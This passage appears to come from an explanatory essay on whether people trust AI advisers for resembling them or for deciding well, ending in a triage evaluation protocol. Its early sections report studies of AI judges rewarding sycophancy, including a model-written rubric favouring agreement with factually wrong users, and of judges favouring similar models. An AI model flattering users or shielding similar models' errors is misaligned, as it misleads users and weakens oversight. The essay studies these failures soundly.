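Collecting people's preferences is slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model compare or grade responses instead. Whether the model rewards flattery depends partly on its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking guides for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness. The guide for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for this.

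The researchers trained a small Llama model with each guide, and again with a guide that rewarded the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original guides, 36.9% with the opposite ones and 37.9% with a neutral judge. In all 20 pairs, the original guide produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. When they chose values at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others less.

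A judge may also favour systems that resemble the judge itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine language models as judges. To measure similarity, they started from a formula in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a paper by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will agree often anyway:

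similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the rate at which two models with accuracies p and q would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were independent. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate should agree in this sense on 82% of questions, which would give a similarity of 0. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to reflect each model's confidence.

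The judges marked other models' answers to thousands of hard questions without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. This was partly because similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model as right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen was right 41% of the time and the Llama 51%.

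A simple explanation that involves no favouritism is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows, so it tends to accept any answer it would have given itself, including mistakes. Its mark then partly measures how often the answers agree with its own. Goel and colleagues compare the effect to Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga's findings about Spanish examiners, who may also have judged honestly but known some areas better than others.

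The evidence is correlational, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. The judges were also fairly small by current standards. Accuracy had more influence on the stronger ones' judgments, but the bias may not fade as judges improve. The paper also found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A developer who replaces one AI judge with another may therefore get one that misses the same errors.

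### When the argument fails

**Visible outcomes.** A developer who can check whether a decision was right doesn't need to use agreement as a substitute. In programming, for example, a mimic that repeats the user's bugs will fail the tests. Users can also respond to accuracy directly, as Lu and Yin's participants did once they knew how often the model was right. However, outcomes are often only partly visible. A hospital may learn that a patient it sent home got worse, but it never learns whether a patient it admitted would have been fine at home.

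On questions of value, such as which holiday to take or how much risk to accept in one's own operation, the person deciding sets the standard for a good decision. In the formula, the person is then always right (p = 1), and the rate of agreement equals the system's accuracy (q). A system that always agrees is always right, so mimicry is not a fault. Measures like the alignment score in DARPA's triage programme are easiest to justify for such decisions. But few decisions are purely about values, and p falls below 1 again if someone chooses in a panic what they would reject when calm.

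A system gains less by agreeing with its user if another person scores it. Suppose the user and the judge are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. A system that copies the user will agree with the judge in 58% of cases, while an independent system that is right 90% of the time will agree with the judge in 66%, so the more accurate system scores higher.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training would produce less sycophancy if the people who compared responses had not written the prompts, because a user who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the response that shares it. They have not tested this, but Sharma and colleagues gave crowdworkers truthful answers and convincing sycophantic ones to compare, in response to misconceptions the crowdworkers had not voiced themselves. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answers, but less reliably when the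 misconception was harder to recognise.

Independent judges help less when they share the user's mistakes, as people often do with popular misconceptions. If the judge makes half of the same mistakes as the user, the system that copies the user agrees with the judge in 70% of cases and again scores higher than the more accurate system. With these figures, the copying system scores higher once the judge shares more than about 43% of the user's mistakes.

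## How an evaluation can separate the two sources of trust

An evaluator can't tell from one system's high delegation rate whether people trust it because it resembles them or because it decides well. To find out, the evaluator can vary similarity and competence separately and compare their effects. This takes four systems, with one accurate and one inaccurate system that resemble the user, and one of each that don't. Each participant works with one of the four, picked at random, and then chooses whether to let it decide new cases.

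Suppose participants delegate at these rates, which are invented:

| | Accurate system | Inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Like the participant | 80% | 65% |
| Unlike the participant | 50% | 35% |

On average, participants delegate to the similar systems 72.5% of the time and to the dissimilar ones 42.5%, so similarity raises delegation by 30 percentage points. They delegate to the accurate systems 65% of the time and to the inaccurate ones 50%, so competence adds 15 points. An evaluator who tested only the similar, accurate system would see a rate of 80% and might credit all of it to accuracy. If the evaluator compared that system only with the dissimilar, inaccurate one, they would find a 45-point gap but couldn't tell how much of it came from similarity and how much from competence.

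In this example, accuracy adds 15 points whether or not the system resembles the participant. In practice, the effect of accuracy may depend on similarity. In the first of Marks and colleagues' experiments with coloured shapes, accuracy raised a source's share of choices by 11 points when its politics differed from the participant's, but by only 3 points when they matched. A hospital would want to know about this kind of pattern, because it could mean that doctors stop checking accuracy once a system seems to think as they do. The pattern did not recur in the second experiment.

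A developer can easily vary a system's manner or opinions without changing its accuracy. Decisions are harder, because the gap in accuracy between a person and a system limits how often they can agree. There is still room within that limit. These four advisers would suit a participant who is right in 70 of 100 practice cases:

| Adviser | Is right | Agrees with the participant | Is right where the participant is wrong | Is wrong where the participant is right |
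|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like, accurate | 80 | 84 | 13 | 3 |
| Like, inaccurate | 60 | 84 | 3 | 13 |
| Unlike, accurate | 80 | 56 | 27 | 17 |
| Unlike, inaccurate | 60 | 56 | 17 | 27 |

The two accurate advisers are right equally often overall, but when they contradict the participant, the similar one is right in 13 of 16 cases (81%) and the dissimilar one in 27 of 44 (61%). The evaluator should therefore follow the practice cases with new ones in which all participants see the same advice, as Lu and Yin did. Any difference between groups must then come from what participants learned from the practice cases. Some of that difference may still be reasonable, because a participant who kept count would have good reason to take the similar adviser's objections more seriously.

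### Putting likeness and competence on one scale

The relative size of the two effects depends on how much the systems differed in likeness and accuracy, so the invented rates don't show that likeness matters twice as much as competence. Suppose the like systems shared the participant's priorities in 90% of cases and the unlike ones in 30%, while the accurate systems were right 85% of the time and the inaccurate ones 70%. A 60-point difference in likeness then raised delegation by 30 points, and a 15-point difference in accuracy raised it by 15. Each 10 points of likeness added 5 points of delegation, and each 10 points of accuracy added 10.

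In Marks and colleagues' results, shared politics added about twice as much as accuracy to a source's share of choices, but the sources also differed twice as much in politics as in accuracy. With the same adjustment, politics added 1.9 points and accuracy 2.1 for every 10 points of difference, so neither had a clear advantage.

Differences between sources can also be measured by how easy they are to notice, which can vary even when the gap in percentage points is the same. In those experiments, telling a source that is right 80% of the time from one that guesses takes about four times as many answers as telling a source that agrees 80% of the time from one that agrees 20%. Participants saw each source answer 20 questions of each kind, so they would have needed roughly 80 questions about shapes to learn as much about accuracy as they did about politics. An evaluator can correct for this by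 extending the practice until participants can identify the accurate systems as reliably as the politically similar ones.

For a buyer, the most useful scale for comparing accuracy and likeness may be the range found among products on sale. If these products differ by 5 points in accuracy and 40 in likeness, likeness could determine most purchases even though each point of accuracy has a larger effect.

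The evaluator can also express the effect of similarity in points of accuracy. In the invented figures, each additional point of accuracy raises delegation by one point, so the full difference in similarity has the same effect as 30 points of accuracy. Participants would be as willing to delegate to a similar system with 60% accuracy as to a dissimilar one with 90%. This extends the trend well beyond the accuracies tested, so a real evaluation would need at least three levels of similarity and three of accuracy to check whether the trend is linear.

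### What people do with opposing advice

A delegation rate measures how many people would hand over a decision, but not whether they can tell good advice from bad. To measure that, the evaluator needs to record each participant's answer before and after the advice and concentrate on cases where the advice contradicts the first answer.

Cases of agreement reveal very little, since people almost never abandon an answer after a system confirms it. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, people did so in about 1% of all decisions. Agreement can still make people more confident, so their confidence is worth recording too.

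When the advice opposes a participant's answer to a yes-or-no question, one of the two must be right. There are four possible results:

| | Participant switches | Participant keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Corrects a mistake | Misses a correction |
| The advice is wrong | Makes a new mistake | Avoids a mistake |

Two measures of appropriate reliance follow from this table. Raees and Papangelis trace them to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023:

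relative AI reliance = mistakes corrected / (mistakes corrected + corrections missed)

relative self-reliance = mistakes avoided / (mistakes avoided + new mistakes made)

Someone who always follows opposing advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Suppose a participant uses the unlike, accurate adviser from the earlier table, switches to its answer in 18 of the 27 cases where it is right and keeps their own answer in 12 of the 17 where it is wrong. Their relative AI reliance is 67% and their relative self-reliance is 71%. Their final answer is right in 83 of the 100 cases, compared with 70 for the participant alone and 80 for the adviser.

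Many studies use cruder measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no consensus on how to measure it. Ten took what they call the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and disregards the person's first answer. Another ten used measures like the two above, and the remaining two assessed whether the technology's influence on people's decisions was beneficial or harmful.

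The traditional view is especially misleading when advisers differ in how much they are like the participant. Suppose a participant ignores all advice. Their final answers match those of an accurate adviser that is like them in 67 of the 80 cases where the adviser is right and 17 of the 20 where it is wrong. An evaluator taking the traditional view would count those 17 matches as 85% over-reliance, even though the adviser had no influence. With an equally accurate adviser that is unlike them, the same participant would match the wrong advice in only 3 of 20 cases, and the evaluator would report 15%.

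Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded a first answer in at least some of their tasks, so most researchers already collect the necessary data. Twenty also collected subjective ratings such as trust or confidence, which Raees and Papangelis say do not necessarily reveal appropriate reliance. Collecting both seems to do little harm. In a comparison from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who had to rate their trust were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people who did not, and the two groups switched answers about equally often.

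### Discernment and readiness to accept

In another invented example, participants follow a dissimilar adviser's opposing advice 60% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. They follow a similar adviser's opposing advice 80% of the time when it is right and 63% when it is wrong. Relative AI reliance is higher for the similar adviser (80% against 60%), but relative self-reliance is lower (37% against 60%), so it is hard to say whether similarity made participants better or worse at using advice.

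Signal detection theory separates a person's discernment from their threshold for following advice, which these percentages mix together. It assumes that a person finds each piece of advice more or less convincing and follows it if it is convincing enough. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is more convincing than some right advice. *Discernment*, or sensitivity, is how much more convincing the person finds right advice than wrong advice on average. The *threshold* is how convincing advice must be before the person follows it.

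Let H be the share of right opposing advice that people follow and F the share of wrong opposing advice. If both kinds of advice vary in convincingness according to normal distributions with the same spread, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity, c is the threshold, and z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve (so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1). A negative c means that people lean towards accepting advice.

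For the unlike adviser, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(40%) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.51 and c is 0. For the like adviser, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(63%) is 0.332, so d′ is again 0.51 but c is −0.59. Participants tell right advice from wrong equally well with both advisers, so likeness has only made them more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is right.

Lowering the threshold is not always a mistake. Let r be the share of opposing advice that is right. With the unlike adviser, participants end up right in 60% of opposing cases whatever r is. With the like adviser, they end up right in 80% of the cases where the advice is right and 37% of those where it is wrong, so they do better overall if r is above about 53% and worse if it is below. The threshold that gives the most right answers is

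c = ln[(1 − r) / r] / d′

If 70% of opposing advice is right and d′ is 0.51, the best threshold is about −1.7, which means following 97% of right advice and 92% of wrong advice. People this poor at telling right advice from wrong do best by deferring almost every time. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often a system's opposing advice is right before calling its users too trusting.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on used-car prices. 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether sellers' prices were reasonable, with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, with a written explanation for each verdict. The extra detail made participants more likely to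 follow both right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%).

The table applies the formulas to these rates and to estimates from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment.

| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented unlike adviser | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Invented like adviser | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 |
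| Mishra and colleagues, verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Mishra and colleagues, full detail | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, unlike errors | 35.7% | 12.2% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, human-like errors | 46.7% | 33.7% | 0.34 | 0.25 |

In the car experiment, the threshold moved much more than sensitivity. This fits Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that detail made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to detect. However, they did not record a first judgement, so their rates include cases in which participants would have given the same answer without the advice.

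Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants had a lower threshold for the adviser with human-like errors, as in the invented example, but they also showed less discernment with it. The difference in discernment may not be due to likeness, because the other adviser made its mistakes on easier cases. Only an experiment that gives both groups the same advice on the same cases can show whether likeness itself affects discernment.

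In yes-or-no questions, advice that contradicts a participant's first answer is right exactly when that answer was wrong. Discernment here therefore means recognising one's own mistakes. An evaluator cannot assume that people who do this well would also catch a system's errors in cases they had not thought about.

### Irrelevant likeness and outcome feedback

The crossed design shows how much likeness affects trust, but not whether people have a good reason to care about it. An evaluator can test this with a placebo, a kind of likeness that has no bearing on the task. For example, a triage system might open with small talk that expresses the medic's own taste in music. If this increases delegation as much as shared priorities do, the medics are probably not responding to the priorities themselves.

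Marks and colleagues used politics as the placebo. To keep sources with the participant's politics from also resembling the participant in the task itself, they had all four sources give the same answers as the participant on about half of the shapes, and on exactly half in the second experiment. Mishra and colleagues took a similar precaution with an AI that formed one partial verdict on a car from photographs and another from specifications. They chose cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign of accuracy. Participants who could see the two verdicts agree still followed the advice more.

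Another possible explanation is that people rely on similarity only because they lack better evidence of competence. An evaluation can test this by telling some participants the outcome of each case. If the explanation is correct, the effect of similarity should shrink once participants can see who was right. It did shrink in Lu and Yin's second experiment, in which participants learned the model's accuracy. But in the experiment with coloured shapes, participants got feedback on every practice case and still preferred like-minded sources.

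People need time to learn from feedback how accurate an assistant is. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use one simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose to answer themselves or let the assistant do it, then saw the right answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required given their prior expectations. An evaluator who stops after ten cases might mistake participants' slow learning for indifference to accuracy.

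Participants also carried their expectations into the next task, even though the tasks were unrelated. Those who ended one task believing the assistant 10 points more accurate began the next believing it 3 to 4 points more accurate. Similarly, in an experiment where everyone tries all four systems, a good first system could lead participants to overrate the second. Giving each participant only one system avoids this. Randomising the order doesn't remove the effect, but it spreads it evenly across the systems.

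### Beliefs about accuracy

Biswas and colleagues also measured what predicts delegation. The odds that participants would delegate rose by about 20% with each 10-point increase in how accurate they believed the assistant to be, and fell by about 14% with each 10-point increase in confidence in their own ability. People seem to compare the system with themselves when deciding whether to delegate.

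This result supports the view that people delegate on the basis of competence, but it does not show where their beliefs about competence come from. The experiment did not vary likeness, and agreement can raise ratings of competence even when a system performs no better.

With the crossed design, an evaluator can measure how much likeness affects perceived competence by asking participants to estimate how often their system is right. Suppose two systems are both right 80% of the time, but participants put the one more like them at 86% and the other at 76%. Likeness has then raised perceived competence by 10 points. The evaluator should report this gap separately and not control for perceived competence when estimating the effect of likeness.

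### Other people's systems and other people's ratings

A system matched to one person may also be better in general. To separate the two, an evaluator can give people systems matched to someone else. Suppose developers build system 1 to resemble one doctor and system 2 to resemble another, and each doctor tries both. The invented delegation rates are:

| | System 1 (matched to doctor 1) | System 2 (matched to doctor 2) |
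|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Doctor 2 | 70% | 65% |

The doctors delegate to their own systems 72.5% of the time on average and to each other's 65%, so a personal match adds 7.5 points. Delegation averages 75% for system 1 and 62.5% for system 2, so system 1 has a 12.5-point advantage that does not depend on which doctor it resembles. An evaluator who tested only doctor 1 would have attributed that doctor's whole 20-point gap between the systems to similarity. In practice, the comparison needs many pairs of doctors.

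People other than the user should also rate the systems' decisions, without knowing which system made them or whom it resembles. They should judge every system on the same cases with a scoring guide written in advance, as in a structured interview. If a system resembles its users and they rate its decisions much higher than outsiders do, the resemblance probably explains the difference. But outsiders can miss the same errors as users, so known outcomes are better evidence where they exist.

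Raters' own values can also affect how they interpret a reply. To address this when preparing advice on everyday dilemmas, Park and colleagues asked 42 people to identify the decision each reply recommended and the value it appealed to. The raters did not know what each reply was supposed to express. At least 85% of their judgements had to be correct, and success rates could differ by no more than 5% between raters who endorsed a reply's value and those who did not.

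Selecting systems for trust can reward mimicry, so the evaluator should repeat the tests after the developer has used the results to improve the system. If delegation rises from 60% to 75% after an update but accuracy on new cases stays at 80%, the developer has probably made the system more appealing without making it more competent. The retest needs cases and users that the developer has never seen, because a system could otherwise do well by learning the old ones.

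### Questions without an agreed answer

Most measures of appropriate reliance require a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly applied them to classification tasks with fixed answers, and that generative AI may need different measures. Triage poses the same difficulty, but an evaluator can use the points on which competent medics agree.

One method is to mix cases with a known answer into the evaluation. A medic with one patient who cannot breathe and another with a sprained ankle should treat the first, whatever the medic's values. These cases must look like the others, or developers and systems may handle them differently. They also show only a minimum level of competence, because a system might handle clear cases well and still misjudge subtle ones.

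Another method is to add options that are worse on every value at stake. Suppose one patient needs treatment more urgently than another, is more likely to benefit and would take less time to treat. If the two are otherwise alike, medics should treat that patient first, however they rank urgency, benefit and time. A system that chooses the other patient has made a mistake that different priorities cannot explain. If a system makes no such mistake in 60 varied cases, it probably makes one less than 5% of the time in cases of that kind.

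The evaluator can also score technical quality separately from value trade-offs by asking for predictions as well as decisions. A system might recommend treating a young patient before an old one because it overestimates the young patient's chance of survival, or because it gives priority to the young. If the system also states each patient's chance of survival, the evaluator can check those estimates against outcomes in similar patients. If the estimates are accurate, the system's choice reflects its priorities, which the evaluator can compare with the medic's.

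An evaluation should treat outcomes carefully, because a good decision can turn out badly. In their card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez scored each guess against the best available guess, not the card that came up. If most cards in the pile were red, "red" was the best guess even if a black card came up. They then looked at players whose first guess was the best one separately from the rest. A triage evaluation can similarly compare each decision with the best one given what a medic could have known at the time, so that a system does not lose credit when a patient dies despite sound treatment.

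On pure questions of value, no outside standard determines whether participants were right to follow advice that opposed their own view. The evaluator can still ask them later, when they have more time and information, which decision they endorse. A switch that they still endorse a week later is better than one they regret. Since the advice may have permanently changed their minds, another group should consider the same cases at leisure without seeing any advice.

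Researchers can also use Park and colleagues' method of varying decisions and reasons separately here, but they should first ask participants what they would do instead of inferring it from a questionnaire.

### A protocol for a triage adviser

Suppose an army wants to know why its medics trust a triage system. The numbers in this protocol are suggestions for a simulation with 200 medics.

1. **Plan the analysis.** Before collecting data, publish the main comparisons and say what results would change the decision to use the system. The army might decide, for example, to redesign the system's conversation if irrelevant likeness raises delegation by 10 points or more.
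2. **Write the cases.** Ask experienced clinicians who will not take part to prepare medical cases with known answers, trade-offs that doctrine leaves to the medic's judgement, and trade-offs with an option that is worse on every value. Leave out of the measure of likeness any preference that the law of war forbids.
3. **Record the medics' own decisions.** At least a week before they see any advice, have them decide a set of trade-offs, and use their answers to estimate their priorities.
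4. **Build the advisers.** Start from one system and vary three things independently. It assesses injuries correctly in either 90% or 75% of cases. It has the medic's own priorities or those of another medic who ranks them differently. It opens with small talk in which it either shares the medic's tastes or does not. This makes eight versions, with 25 medics using each.
5. **Let the medics practise.** Give them 30 cases with feedback on the medical outcomes. Then ask how often the adviser was right and how often it shared their priorities, to check that they noticed both differences.
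6. **Offer delegation.** Before each of several new groups of casualties, ask whether the medic wants to decide alone, consult the adviser or let it decide. The choice should have consequences, so let the adviser's decisions count towards the medic's score in the exercise.
7. **Test opposing advice.** Give every medic the same 40 medical cases with the same advice, half of it wrong, and record their answers before and after. Choose yes-or-no cases that about half of the medics in a pilot study got wrong. The advice will then oppose about half of the medics in each case, and each medic will see about ten pieces of right opposing advice and ten of wrong.
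8. **Analyse the results.** Estimate the effects of accuracy, shared priorities and small talk on delegation, and put them on a common scale. Calculate H, F, d′ and c from the opposing advice. Report medical mistakes separately from differences in priorities.
9. **Repeat the test after each major update,** with new cases and new medics.

Because all 200 medics contribute to every comparison, varying three things at once does not require three times as many medics. If medics' individual delegation rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, 200 medics give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 points. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another requires more medics. It would take about 800 to find out either whether accuracy matters 10 points less when the system shares a medic's priorities or whether feedback reduces the effect of likeness by 10 points.

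The main cost is medics' time. Two hours each from 200 medics would cost £24,000 at an assumed £60 an hour, excluding the cost of writing the cases and building the advisers. By comparison, Mishra and colleagues paid their 240 online participants £600 in all, or £2.50 each for about 17 minutes. A smaller organisation could drop the small talk and use fewer medics, but would then detect only large effects. Because half of the advisers are designed to give poor medical advice, the whole study has to take place in simulation, and the organisers must tell the medics afterwards which advice was wrong.

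Simulation limits what the army can learn. Medics may delegate more because nobody can die, or less because they are not exhausted and under fire. Two hours is also too short to show whether they would notice a flattering system's faults after months of use, or lose skills by relying on a good one. And an adviser designed to be wrong in 25% of cases may make different mistakes from a real system with the same accuracy.

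The experiment also cannot show how much shared priorities ought to count, or whose priorities a triage system should have. If medics delegate more to a system that ranks patients as they do, the army will know that its medics care about those priorities, but it would still have to ask the people who might become casualties whether they want the same priorities.
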